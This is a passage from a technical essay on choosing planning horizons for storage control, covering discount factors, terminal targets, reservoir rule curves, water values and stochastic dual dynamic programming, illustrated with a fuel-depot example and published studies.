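Ofoe, Wang and Wu (2025), in *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling*, find a sufficient window more directly. Their algorithm calculates the best plan for the whole period, then simulates a rolling controller with a two-hour window, a three-hour window and so on, until every action the controller carries out matches the full plan.

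One test compared planning windows of different lengths for a battery that holds 10 megawatt-hours and can charge or discharge at 1 megawatt, using Danish prices for the first three months of 2024. A 60-hour window reproduced every action in the full plan, and therefore its whole profit. With a four-hour window, profit was more than 40% lower. Windows of 24 and 48 hours, which are common in practice, also fell short of the full plan.

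The battery in that test lost 15% of the energy each way and 1% of its contents every hour. When Ofoe and colleagues reduced the losses to 10% each way and removed the leak, no window up to 88 hours reproduced the full plan. The lost profit may still be small, because an efficient battery that doesn't leak has many different schedules with nearly the same profit, and the algorithm counts any difference in the actions as a failure. Ofoe and colleagues had criticised the forced-empty, forced-full test for handling such ties badly. The current version of that test deals with exact ties by checking whether any pair of equally good plans agrees, so it is less strict than the algorithm on this point.

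Both methods require prices that nobody has in advance. They are useful for studying last year's data and less useful for choosing tonight's window, when the forecast will be partly wrong. de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore separate two lengths. The *effective horizon* is the window beyond which more information adds no profit, even with perfect foresight. The *optimal horizon* is the window that earns the most with the forecasts actually available. They call the difference the uncertainty gap:

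$$\text{uncertainty gap} = H_{\text{eff}} - H_{\text{opt}}$$

In one set of simulations based on Estonia's day-ahead market, a battery that takes six hours to discharge did best with a 29-hour planning window when forecasts were almost perfect. The best window fell to nine hours with forecast errors of roughly the size seen in that market, and to five hours with errors as large as those in the balancing market, where grid operators buy short-notice corrections to supply and demand.

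The researchers then used real prices and real forecasts from both markets. The "possible loss" in the next table is the largest fall in revenue they found from using a window longer than the best one.

| Hours to discharge the battery | Best window, day-ahead prices | Possible loss | Best window, balancing prices | Possible loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 hours | 0.2% | 4 hours | 6.4% |
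| 2 | 7 hours | 9.0% | 4 hours | 78.7% |
| 4 | 10 hours | 5.4% | 5 hours | 43.7% |
| 6 | 18 hours | 1.0% | 5 hours | 34.6% |

With day-ahead prices, slower batteries benefited from longer planning windows, and planning too far ahead did limited damage. Balancing prices are much harder to predict. With these prices, the best window was four or five hours for every battery, and a longer one could eliminate most of the revenue.

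Simulated forecasts can also lead to the wrong choice of horizon. For the six-hour battery, the best day-ahead window was nine hours in simulation but 18 hours with real forecasts. The simulated errors grew smoothly the further ahead the forecast looked, while real day-ahead forecasts follow daily patterns and stayed more useful at long range.

These figures come from two-week samples, and de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues treat both markets as simple opportunities to buy low and sell high, which is not how the balancing market works. They also found long flat stretches in many of the revenue curves, where windows several hours apart earned almost the same, so searching for the exact best hour there would be a waste of effort.

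None of the batteries was used for seasonal storage, and the data covered only two weeks. The results therefore support leaving out unreliable hourly prices, but not ignoring the winter. A plan for a heat store can use a short window for prices and account for everything later with a calendar-based level or value for the stored heat, as the six-day campus plan did.

### Discount factors as soft horizons

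A reinforcement-learning system often has no fixed window, only a discount factor $\gamma$, which gives a sequence of rewards $R_0, R_1, R_2, \ldots$ the value

$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \cdots$$

The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is used as a rule of thumb for the planning horizon. A discount factor of 0.9 gives 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) notes that some planning programs stop their search after that many steps. Without such a cut-off, steps beyond the horizon still count. At 0.9, the first ten steps have about 65% of the total weight and all the later steps share the rest.

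The depot shows what this does to preparation. Suppose its software now plans over all 20 weeks but discounts each week by $\gamma$. The depot pays for fuel at the start of the week and pays for storage at the end. A unit bought $m$ weeks before the season opens is worth its cost if

$$100\,\gamma^m > 10 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots + \gamma^m .$$

The left side is the discounted value of avoiding a $100 shortage. The right side is the price of the fuel plus the discounted cost of storing it.

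With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, a unit bought 12 weeks ahead is worth $28.24 and costs $16.46, so the software starts buying in week 9 and fills the tank on time. With 0.8, the same unit is worth $6.87 and costs $13.73, so the software waits. Nine weeks ahead, a unit still costs slightly more ($13.46) than it is worth ($13.42). The software starts buying eight weeks ahead, in week 13, and ends 20 units short. The depot's actual bill is $2,580, the same as with a hard eight-week window.

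The rule of thumb would have suggested ten weeks for the first planner and five for the second. Both started earlier because a shortage costs ten times as much as the fuel. If a missing unit cost only $30, the planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would start six weeks ahead, even though filling the whole tank would still be worthwhile without discounting. When preparation starts depends on the cost of a shortage as well as on $\gamma$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ can't replace a calculation of the lead time.

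Replanning doesn't solve the depot's problem, although it partly helped in the Greek power study. Because the discount factor is constant, the depot's software plans in week 1 to start in week 13, and keeps that plan every week until it is too late.

The length of a step matters just as much as the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is almost two years with weekly steps but only about four days with hourly steps. With hourly steps, a loss six months away gets less than a billionth of a billionth of its full weight. To give that loss half its weight, an hourly controller would need a discount factor of about 0.99984.

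### When a lower discount factor gives better decisions

Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 why setting $\gamma$ as close to 1 as possible can backfire when the software has learned its model from limited data, even if the designer cares about the distant future.

The discount factor used to judge the results, $\gamma_e$, can be separated from the one used to plan, $\gamma$. The designer's goals determine $\gamma_e$, which stays fixed, while $\gamma$ is a setting of the planning method. Lowering $\gamma$ works like using a simpler statistical model to avoid fitting noise. If $\gamma$ is 0, the best policy is to take the largest immediate reward in each situation, so errors about what happens next are harmless. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the model. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them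 can be optimal under some model when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. A planner with little data can then easily choose a policy that looks good only because of chance errors in its model.

Their main result is an upper limit on the loss:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

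The first term accounts for the loss from planning with too short a horizon, and it falls to zero when $\gamma$ reaches $\gamma_e$. The second accounts for the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the number of observations $n$ of each action in each situation increases. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal, and $\delta$ is the small probability that the limit fails to hold. Because raising $\gamma$ reduces the first term but increases the second, an intermediate $\gamma$ usually gives the lowest limit.

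Jiang and colleagues checked this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with $\gamma_e$ set to 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience and tried a range of values for $\gamma$. The best value averaged well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the planner received more. *POMRL* (2022) finds the same pattern and adds that reliable prior knowledge of how the world behaves also lengthens the best horizon. The calendar is this kind of knowledge, so a system with the seasons built into its model should be able to plan usefully further ahead than one that must learn them from a few weeks of data.

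*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends the analysis to the kind of problem as well as the amount of data. One of its main measures is how strongly actions affect what happens next. If they have no effect, as at a depot that can't store fuel, planning only one step ahead loses nothing. The other is how much the value of the best policy depends on where the system starts. Both measures tend to be smaller when a system can observe only part of its surroundings, as is true of most real controllers, so a short horizon may lose less there than it would with full information. Some of the paper's bounds are loose, and Lefebvre and Durand present this advantage as a possibility supported by their experiments, not a general rule.

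*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows the opposite risk. It compares two planners on tasks where gathering information before acting can help. One planner's objective includes information gain as well as reward, and the other's includes only reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the two behaved alike on the tasks that needed several observations, because discounting shrank the benefit of later observations too much for it to affect the choice. At 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of choosing between uncertain options. On a third task, which offered only one kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor tested.

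Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the discount factor $\gamma$ by cross-validation. The designer splits the data into parts, learns a model from some of them, and uses the rest to check which $\gamma$ gives the best results. In their experiments, this came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. But their random problems had no store to fill before a known date, and the method can only detect events that are in the data. The Indiana heating controller learned from 29 days in November, so every part of the split would contain only November days, and no choice of $\gamma$ would score better by preparing for July.

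## Can a later season be written in as a level the system must hold?

The depot's four-week software can fill the tank on time if every plan has to end with enough fuel in the tank. A *terminal target* is a level that a stock must reach at the end of each planning window. The six-day plans that Prat and colleagues tested in the campus building had a terminal target for the heat store.

### Working back from the event

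To find the target, the designer starts at the event and works backwards. The tank must hold 60 units at the end of week 20. At most 5 can arrive during that week, so it must hold at least 55 at the end of week 19, 50 at the end of week 18, and so on. For the end of any week $t$, the stock $s_t$ must satisfy

$$s_t \ge \max\bigl(0,\; 60 - 5(20 - t)\bigr).$$

The term $5(20-t)$ is the most fuel that can still arrive before the season opens. The formula gives a minimum of zero through week 8, 5 units in week 9 and 20 units in week 12.

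The software still plans only four weeks ahead. In week 6, its window ends with week 9, so the plan must finish with 5 units. It schedules them for week 9, because buying earlier would add holding costs, and orders nothing yet. In week 9, the window ends with week 12, when the tank must hold 20 units, so the software has to buy 5 units a week, starting immediately. It keeps buying 5 units a week until the tank is full, and the depot spends $990, the same as the full-horizon benchmark. A one-week window would work just as well, since the software would still have to end week 9 with 5 units.

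This floor is the lowest safe level, which isn't always the cheapest one. Suppose the supplier had offered fuel at $2 a unit in week 4. Buying 5 units then and holding them until week 9 would have cost $7 a unit instead of $10. The software would not have bought them, because the floor for week 7, the end of its window, is still zero. A terminal value, which assigns a value to leftover fuel in the objective, could have made the purchase worthwhile.

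### When a delivery fails

The schedule uses the supplier's full capacity from week 9 onwards, so a missed delivery can't be made up later. Suppose the delivery in week 12 doesn't arrive and the tank holds 15 units instead of 20. The next plan has to end week 16 with 40 units, but four full deliveries would bring the tank only to 35. If the target is a hard limit, the optimiser reports that the problem has no solution, at a time when the depot most needs to keep ordering.

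The usual remedy is to allow a shortfall but penalize it. The designer introduces a shortfall variable $d \ge 0$, requires only that the final stock plus $d$ reach the target, and adds a penalty of $P$ dollars per unit of $d$ to the objective. With $P = 100$, the real cost of a missing unit, the software keeps ordering 5 units a week. The depot enters the season with 55 units and a total bill of $1,395, including $500 for the 5 missing units.

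The target can be useless if the penalty for missing it is too small. A unit bought in the first week of a four-week window costs $14 by the end of the window, including storage. If the penalty is only $12 per missing unit, the software schedules the purchase for the end of the plan, where storage adds less. It postpones the purchase again each time the window moves forward, and orders nothing until week 17, when the window first includes the real cost of a shortage.

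*Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* (2026) tests a range of penalty weights in an energy system with a battery and a heat store. The battery stayed close to its reference path at every window length only when the weight was at least 300. The paper recommends 1,000, which leaves a margin without adding much cost.

The shape of the penalty matters too. *Stochastic decomposition applied to large-scale hydro valleys management* (2017) plans a year of dam operation in monthly steps and uses a quadratic penalty around a target final volume, so doubling a shortfall quadruples the penalty. This discourages large shortfalls but barely penalizes very small ones, so the planner will usually accept a slight one. *Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change* (2025) applies one penalty when the water rises above a safety level and another when it falls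 below the level needed for tourism on the lake.

The depot could also move its whole schedule forward by a week, so that the tank is full by the end of week 19. This costs an extra $60 in storage when every delivery arrives, but saves $385 when one fails. If at most one delivery fails per season, the earlier schedule saves money on average when a failure occurs in more than about one season in seven.

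### Reservoir rule curves

Reservoir operators used schedules like this before receding-horizon control existed. These schedules, called *rule curves*, set a minimum or maximum reservoir level for each time of year. One of the best documented is in the Columbia River Treaty Entities' *Columbia River Treaty Entity Agreement Regarding an Assured Operating Plan for 2024-2025* (2024), the plan that Canada and the United States use to coordinate dams on the river.

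The operating year runs from August to July, and the reservoirs should be full again by 31 July. The plan includes a refill curve for the Mica reservoir in British Columbia, with these minimum levels in thousands of second-foot-days. A thousand second-foot-days is the volume that a flow of 1,000 cubic feet per second delivers in a day, or about 2.4 million cubic metres.

| End of month | Minimum storage (thousand second-foot-days) | Share of full |
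|---|---:|---:|
| December | 98.3 | 3% |
| March | 88.0 | 2% |
| April | 176.4 | 5% |
| May | 954.4 | 27% |
| June | 2,520.0 | 71% |
| July | 3,529.2 | 100% |

The calculation works like the one for the tank, with a river in place of the supplier. Between the end of June and the end of July, storage has to rise by 1,009.2. The plan also assumes that the dam releases 24,000 cubic feet per second in July to generate power, which uses another 744. The curve therefore implies that the river will supply about 1,753 that month.

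The inflows come from 1930–31, which had the second-lowest January-to-July flow in a 30-year record. About 95% of years should be wetter. The floor can be close to zero in March because, even in a dry year, most of the refill comes between May and July.

A second curve covers another later need by keeping enough water to meet guaranteed electricity demand through the worst dry spell in the record, which lasted 42 months from September 1928. In its first year, this curve requires 2,218.1 at Mica at the end of December, more than 20 times the refill floor. From August to December, the operating curve follows the higher of the two.

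The plan adds up the curves for Mica and two other reservoirs and applies the total to all three together. Operators may use water above the total to generate extra electricity. They may go below it only to meet guaranteed demand, so this minimum is not absolute either.

### Levels from which the system can always continue

The depot can still fill the tank on time from any fuel level on or above its curve, but no series of orders will fill it on time from a level below. An empty tank in week 15, for example, is physically possible, but it is below the curve and can no longer be filled on time.

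Mathematicians call the set of states from which a system can reach a target, without breaking any limits on the way, a *capture basin*. If the limits have to hold for ever instead of until a final date, the corresponding set is the *viability kernel*:

$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{x \in K : \text{some sequence of allowed actions keeps the state in } K \text{ for ever}\}$$

Here $K$ is the set of acceptable states, such as all fuel levels between empty and full. The kernel can be much smaller than $K$ because it leaves out acceptable states that inevitably lead to unacceptable ones.

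Bouhmady, Serhani and Raissi (2025), in *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies*, apply both ideas to a manufacturer that must keep its inventory and production within limits. In the short term it can adjust its prices and advertising, and in the long term it can also invest in quality. They find the safe combinations by solving a differential equation numerically. One reason they give is that model predictive control can have no feasible plan when constraints are tight or conflict.

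An exact kernel is hard to compute for a system with many stocks, since the number of combinations grows very quickly. A designer can instead use a smaller *terminal set* that is easier to describe. Every plan must end inside the set, and from every state in it, at least one allowed action must lead to another state in the set. This guarantees that each feasible plan has a feasible successor:

1. Today's plan ends inside the terminal set.
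2. The controller carries out the first action and moves the window forward.
3. The remaining actions are still allowed and still end inside the set.
4. At least one further action stays inside the set, and adding it completes a new plan.

In week 9, for example, the depot's plan ends with 20 units in stock in week 12. After the first delivery, the remaining three still bring the stock to 20, and another delivery in week 13 raises it to 25, exactly the minimum for that week. The software may find a cheaper plan, but it will always have at least this one.

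Engineers call this property *recursive feasibility*. It depends on the model being right, so one missed delivery can break it. It also requires a feasible plan at the start. As *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC* notes, the planning window must be long enough for the system to reach a hard terminal condition from its current state. The campus building's targets guaranteed neither recursive feasibility nor a feasible starting plan, so its shortest windows sometimes had no feasible plan.

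### Targets from a slower plan

The depot's target can be calculated in one line of arithmetic, but when prices and demand vary, a common solution is to plan in two layers. A slow layer covers a long period in little detail and sets the stock levels to reach. A fast layer plans the next day or week in detail and must meet those levels.

*Hierarchical MPC Schemes for Periodic Systems using Stochastic Programming* (Kumar, Wenzel and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of this for systems that repeat a cycle and tests it in simulation on a half-megawatt-hour battery, using real electricity prices and demand data for a university campus. The battery could earn money by trading energy and helping to keep the grid's frequency steady, and it could reduce the campus's monthly charge for peak demand.

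The slow layer sets two targets for each day: the charge the battery must hold at the start and end, and the highest power draw from the grid. After each day, it finds the pair of targets that would have given the lowest average cost over all the days so far. The fast layer uses a forecast to plan the next 24 hours within these targets. Forecast errors can therefore make a day's schedule worse, but they don't affect the targets, which depend only on what actually happened.

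Kumar and colleagues proved that the targets approach the best possible ones as data accumulate, if the best plan repeats each cycle and the cycles are like independent draws from the same distribution. Over 300 simulated days, the two-layer controller cost $139,978, which was 2.89% more than the $136,050 cost of the best repeating plan with perfect information.

The charge target quickly settled at 59% of capacity, but the peak target took much longer because the highest demand didn't occur until day 264. A delay like this would be a serious weakness in a seasonal store, which fills in summer and empties in winter and so provides one example a year instead of one a day. Treating each day as a separate cycle wouldn't help, since January and July days don't come from the same distribution. A method that learns only from its own past could need decades to find a good level for the autumn.

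The slow layer can plan ahead instead, but its horizon must be long enough. In *Full Timescale Hierarchical MPC-MTIP Framework for Hybrid Energy Storage Management* (2026), the top layer is meant to handle storage between seasons. It plans ten days ahead in hourly steps, a length chosen partly to keep the forecasts accurate. Ten days is too short for managing a seasonal store, so this layer would also need a seasonal target.

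A short reference path can be good enough when the constraint is monthly rather than seasonal. *Economic MPC with an Online Reference Trajectory for Battery Scheduling* (Cortes-Aguirre, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a battery controller for sites that pay a monthly charge on peak demand. The controller's theoretical guarantees require a reference path covering the whole month, but the practical version used a 48-hour path and a 48-hour planning window, along with limits on the battery's charge to protect its long-term level. This version reduced the annual cost by 2% compared with a conventional controller.

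### Targets learned from past years

A designer can also optimise each past year as a whole and train a model to predict the levels in the resulting plans. Karlsson, Vouros and colleagues did this in *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Long Term Energy Storage Using Machine Learning* for a plant with four boilers, a hot-water store and a hydrogen store. The plant must supply a district heating network and earns money by selling electricity.

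They took data from 2016, created artificial years by varying the prices and heat demand, and calculated the best long-range plan for each year. A neural network then learned to predict how much each store should charge or discharge in a day. Its inputs included the time of year, the current storage levels, and average prices and heat demand over the following weeks. An ordinary optimiser planned the details, using the predicted storage level as its target for the end of the day.

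With a one-day window, this method earned 97% of the long-range optimum's profit on 2017 data, and using the previous year's best levels earned 96%. With a one-week window, both methods matched the optimum to two decimal places. Karlsson and colleagues explain that a weekly plan can absorb errors in its target because the target applies seven days ahead and the controller carries out only the first day before replanning.

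The neural network's predictions were not very accurate, with average errors of 25% of the largest daily change in the hydrogen store and 20% in the heat store. Another learning method, gradient boosting, had smaller errors (14% and 16%), but plans based on its predictions earned only 94% of the optimal profit with a one-day window. It had learned to predict almost no charging or discharging, which is often close to the right amount but makes poor use of a store. Designers should therefore compare learned targets by the profit or cost of the resulting plans, not by prediction error.

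The method's main advantage was speed. A one-day plan took 1.78 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for a simplified long-range optimisation and more than 30 hours for the full model. The evidence that learning gives better targets than copying last year's is weak. The difference was one percentage point of profit in a single test year, and the test used actual prices where a real plant would need forecasts. The stores could also end the year at different levels, which affects the comparison. Learned targets may be more useful in a year that differs greatly from the last, because they can respond to changes in prices and demand.

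### Wet years, dry years and forced returns

A fixed target doesn't change between wet and dry years. At Lake Mendocino in California, the rule curve caps storage to leave room for floodwater. Petaluma360's *Lake Mendocino gets more water under new dam operating rules* reports that for 60 years the manual required operators to release water above 68,400 acre-feet in winter. In December 2012, a storm brought 25,000 acre-feet into the lake, and operators released it as the manual required. The next year was the driest on record. The *FIRO Executive Summary* from CW3E, a weather and water research centre in San Diego, reports that the lake was extremely low by December 2013 and stayed low through 2014.

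The operators needed only a fairly short forecast to avoid this. They can safely keep extra water if no major storm is due for several days and they have time to release it before the next one arrives. In October 2025, US officials signed a new manual that allows up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra storage when forecasts show it is safe. This was the first change to the flood schedule since 1959, according to Sonoma Water's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). In a 2020 trial, during the third-driest year in a 127-year record, the method increased stored water by 19%.

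The Columbia plan adjusts its floor in a similar way. From January, a variable curve uses forecast inflow to calculate how much water each reservoir needs to refill. Across the plan's 30 historical years, the result for Mica at the end of January ranges from zero, in 16 of the years, to 1,299.0. A wet forecast can lower the standing requirement of 1,266.4, which frees water for generating electricity, but a dry forecast can't raise it. A separate limit keeps the requirement from falling below 208.9.

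Another option is to allow the stock to miss its target in some years. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) requires the water in a dam to reach its target level at the end only with a chosen probability. At 90%, the water could end below that level in one year out of ten, so the planner wouldn't have to hold back enough for the driest years.

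Designers with no good target often require the stock to return to its starting level, so that the plan doesn't run it down. The time allowed for the return should suit the store. *Handling of long-term storage in multi-horizon stochastic programs* (Kaut, 2024) suggests a day or a week for a battery, a season for a small reservoir, a year for a large hydrogen store, and the whole modelled period for a large reservoir. By that standard, the 42 days allowed in the campus building were far too short.

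Even requiring a store to return to its starting level each year can be too strict. In one of Kaut's examples, a store loses 130 units in winter, gains 190 in spring and loses 65 in summer, a net loss of 5. If it starts with 135 units, it never runs out that year, so a rule that it must end with 135 would forbid a harmless plan. But if every year were the same, the store would drop to exactly zero at the end of the second winter and run short during the third.

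Requiring a store to return to its starting level after several years, rather than every year, allows small losses without letting them accumulate. In their long-range optimisation, Karlsson and colleagues required the stores to hold the same amount at the start of 2016 and the end of 2018, but not at the end of each year in between. They could do this because they already had the data for all three years. An operator in 2016 would have had to allow a deficit without knowing whether 2017 would be a good year to make it up.

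## Can a later season be written in as a price on what is used today?

A *terminal value* adds a credit to the objective for each unit of fuel left in the tank at the end of the planning horizon, instead of requiring a set level as a terminal target does. The software buys fuel whenever the credit exceeds the cost of buying and storing it.

### The cost of everything after the window

The right credit follows from a principle the mathematician Richard Bellman stated in the 1950s. Whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal for the situation it starts from. At the end of week 12, for example, the best plan for the remaining weeks depends on how much fuel is in the tank, not on how it got there.

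Let $V_t(s)$ be the lowest expected cost of everything after week $t$ if the tank then holds $s$ units. A planner whose window ends in week $T$ should minimise

$$\text{cost inside the window} \;+\; V_T(s_T).$$

The second term stands for the costs that fall after the planning window. Füllner and Rebennack (2025), in *Stochastic Dual Dynamic Programming and Its Variants*, call it the expected value function. If it is exact, even a planner that looks one week ahead acts optimally, because splitting the total cost at an earlier or later week doesn't change the total.

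We can check this with the depot. A unit bought this week costs $11 by the end of the week, including storage. At the end of week 9, a tank with fewer than 5 units can no longer be filled on time, so one more unit is worth $89, the $100 shortage it avoids minus $11 for 11 more weeks of storage. A one-week planner therefore buys all it can. At the end of week 8, an empty tank can still be filled on time, so another unit would only replace a $10 purchase in week 9, and the planner doesn't spend $11 on it.

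With the exact value, the planner also buys 5 units of the $2 fuel offered in week 4, a bargain it missed with the minimum levels. Each unit costs $3 by the end of that week, including storage, but is worth $6 because it replaces a $10 purchase in week 9 after four more weeks of storage.

These figures are slopes of $V$, the amount the later cost falls if the tank holds one more unit. Economists call this a *shadow price*, the improvement in the best achievable result if a binding limit were loosened by one unit. The shadow price depends on the stock as well as the date. At the end of week 9, the first 5 units in the tank are worth $89 each, the next 5 are worth $10 each, and the last 5 nothing, because buying them in week 20 would cost no more than storing them until then.

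### A flat credit for the depot

Designers rarely know the exact value function, so a simple version might credit every leftover unit with the same amount, say $15. Suppose the depot keeps its four-week window and switches the credit on in week 9. A unit bought that week costs $14 by the end of the window, which is less than the credit, so the software orders 5 units a week until the tank is full. The depot spends $990, the same as the full-horizon benchmark.

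If the credit applies from week 1, the software starts buying then. The tank is full by the end of week 12, and the depot then pays to store 60 units for eight more weeks. The total is $1,470, or $480 more than necessary.

A different flat credit wouldn't solve this. In both week 1 and week 9, the tank is empty, fuel costs $10, and the season is outside the four-week window. The two planning problems are identical, so any credit large enough to start purchases in week 9 also starts them in week 1. A credit that varies with the stock but ignores the date has the same problem, so the credit has to depend on the date.

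The $15 credit is far below the true value of a unit at the end of week 12, which is $92 as long as the tank holds less than 20 units. The credit works only because it exceeds $14, which is what a unit bought in week 9 costs by the end of the window. If fuel rose by $2 to $12 a unit, that cost would be $16. The software would then keep postponing its purchases, as it does when the penalty for missing a target is too small, and the depot would end up 40 units short. With a credit of $92, the price rise would make no difference.

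Unlike a hard target, a credit can't make the problem infeasible after a missed delivery, but it also gives no guarantee about the level.

### Water values

Hydropower engineers call the shadow price of stored water its *water value*. The water in a reservoir costs nothing, but a cubic metre released today can't replace expensive fuel in February. The water value counts that later cost in today's decision about whether to release water. New England's grid operator uses the same idea to price stored fuel.

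PyPSA's *Water Values for Long-Duration Storage Operation*, a worked example for an open-source model of power systems, applies water values to hydrogen. The simulated system has wind, solar and gas power, plus a store that can hold 2 million megawatt-hours of hydrogen and starts the year a quarter full. Electrolysers make the hydrogen from electricity, and turbines turn it back into electricity. The only running cost is gas, which starts at €80 per megawatt-hour and gets more expensive as output rises.

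A water value sets two electricity prices for the store, one below which it should buy and one above which it should sell. Suppose a megawatt-hour of hydrogen is worth €60 and each conversion keeps 60% of the energy. A megawatt-hour of electricity then makes €36 worth of hydrogen, so the electrolysers should run when electricity costs less than €36. Producing a megawatt-hour of electricity uses €100 worth of hydrogen, so the turbines should run when electricity sells for more than €100.

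The example compares four ways of running the same system for a year.

| Planning window | Value of stored hydrogen | Fuel cost (€ million) | Above the full-horizon benchmark |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Whole year | None needed | 1,160.1 | 0% |
| 15 days | None | 1,337.4 | 15.3% |
| 15 days | Exact, for every three-hour step | 1,160.1 | 0.0% |
| 15 days | One average for the year | 1,179.4 | 1.7% |

Without a value for hydrogen, the 15-day planner gained nothing by keeping any for the next window, and the seasonal pattern disappeared. Exact values restored the pattern completely. This confirms the theory but doesn't predict real performance, because the values came from the full-year solution, which already contained the seasonal pattern.

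An exact price doesn't always determine what to do. When electricity costs exactly as much as the hydrogen it would make is worth, running the electrolysers and leaving them idle are equally good. Here, each extra unit of gas power costs a little more than the last, which helps to break such ties.

The single average did surprisingly well, removing 89% of the extra cost, though the fuel bill doesn't count the value of hydrogen left at the end of the year. A flat price nearly works here but failed at the depot because a stored unit's value changes only when the store reaches a limit or when keeping the stock costs something. If a store doesn't leak, storage is free, and the store is neither full nor empty between June and December, a unit must be worth the same in both months. Otherwise, moving some use from one month to the other would reduce the total cost. The depot's tank is empty for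 the first eight weeks and storage costs money every week, so its price has to change over time. PyPSA recommends the flat price only where water values vary modestly over the year.

### Building the value function from straight lines

For one tank, a computer can tabulate $V$ by working backwards from the last week and trying every level. With ten reservoirs of 61 possible levels each, the table would need about 700 million billion entries.

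*Dual dynamic programming* avoids the table by approximating $V$ with straight lines. It works when costs and constraints are linear, because $V$ is then convex, which means that each extra unit of stock saves no more than the one before. A line that touches a convex curve at one point never rises above it. If the planner calculates the later cost at a trial level $\hat s$, along with the shadow price $\lambda$ there, it has a lower limit for every other level:

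$$V(s) \;\ge\; V(\hat s) - \lambda\,(s - \hat s).$$

Such a line is called a *cut*. The approximation at any level is the highest of the cuts found so far.

The depot needs only one. In week 9, with a window that ends in week 12, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Plan the four weeks as if nothing came afterwards. The software buys nothing, so the tank is empty at the end of week 12.
2. Plan the remaining eight weeks from an empty tank. They cost $2,580, and one more unit at the start would save $92.
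3. Add the cut $V_{12}(s) \ge 2{,}580 - 92s$ to the first problem and plan the four weeks again. The software now buys 20 units, and the cut estimates the later cost at $740.
4. Plan the remaining eight weeks from 20 units. They cost exactly $740, so the estimate is right and the calculation stops.

The first four weeks cost $250, which brings the total to $990. In week 1, the same calculation shows that a unit left at the end of week 4 would save only $6, so the software buys nothing. Nobody has to switch a credit on or off, because the second problem already includes the season's date.

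*Stochastic* dual dynamic programming, or SDDP, extends this to many stages and an uncertain future. Pereira and Pinto introduced it in 1991 to improve on the method then used to run Brazil's power system. For a set of reservoirs planned month by month, each round has two passes:

1. The forward pass draws a random sequence of river flows. It goes through the months in order, minimising each month's cost plus the current estimate of later costs, and records the reservoir levels it reaches.
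2. The backward pass starts with the last month. At each recorded level, it solves that month's problem for every possible river flow and averages the costs and shadow prices. The averages form a new cut for the end of the month before. It then moves back a month and repeats the calculation with the improved estimate.

Each round also gives a lower limit on the best achievable expected cost. This limit rises as cuts accumulate, and GAMSPy, a modelling package that includes the method, treats the policy as finished when the limit stops rising. The individual problems are small linear ones. The demonstration in GAMSPy's *How SDDP Works*, with two sampled paths and three possible outcomes at each stage, involves 27 of them per round.

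The description of SDDP.jl, another software package for these problems, compares this approach to Q-learning, in which a program learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error. SDDP instead gets its values from the shadow prices of an explicit model.

Standard SDDP assumes that uncertain events in different stages are independent, but a river that runs low in March is more likely to run low in April. Modellers can treat recent flows as part of the system's state, alongside the reservoir levels, but this makes the problem larger. The approximation is also accurate only near reservoir levels that the forward pass has visited. Elsewhere, the cuts can put the later cost far too low, which makes running a reservoir down to an unvisited level look cheaper than it is.

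### A detailed plan for days, a rough one for months

Real equipment often breaks the assumption of linear costs. An electrolyser has a fixed cost whenever it runs, and its efficiency changes with its power. Modelling this exactly is manageable for a few days but may be impossible for a whole season.

In *Dual dynamic programming for nonlinear control problems over long horizons*, Flamm, Eichler and colleagues (2018) split the plan in two. The first part models the equipment exactly for a short period. The second covers the following months with a simplified linear model, and cuts carry its costs back to the first part as a terminal value. They tested the method on a simulated hydrogen store trading in the Swiss day-ahead electricity market. When the exact part covered less than three days, the controller still came close to the optimum over several months.

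The controller still used simplified information about the later months. The result shows that a short period of detailed planning can be enough when combined with a good estimate of the later months, not that three days of information are enough.

*Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (Flamm, Eichler and colleagues, 2019) gives more detailed figures for hydropower. The energy in a cubic metre of water depends on how far it falls, and so on how full the reservoirs are, which makes the problem nonlinear. The test used two connected reservoirs that take roughly one and two weeks to empty, with 20 days of known prices. Modelling only the next 12 hours exactly brought the result within 3.9% of the optimum, an improvement of 23.7% on using the simplified model throughout. With a better simplified model, and so a better long-range estimate, modelling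 those 12 hours exactly added only 0.4%.

The 20-day plan also had an end, and the researchers valued the water left at that point based on the average electricity price. Lengthening the plan moved this terminal value to a later date, but the plan still needed one.

The method did less well in a larger test, a simulation of five reservoirs in *Dual Dynamic Programming for Long-Term Receding-Horizon Hydro Scheduling with Head Effects* (Flamm, Eichler and colleagues, 2018). Exact one-day planning beat a constant-efficiency model by 4% but reached only 90% of the result of a simpler heuristic, which repeatedly refitted a linear model around its latest plan.

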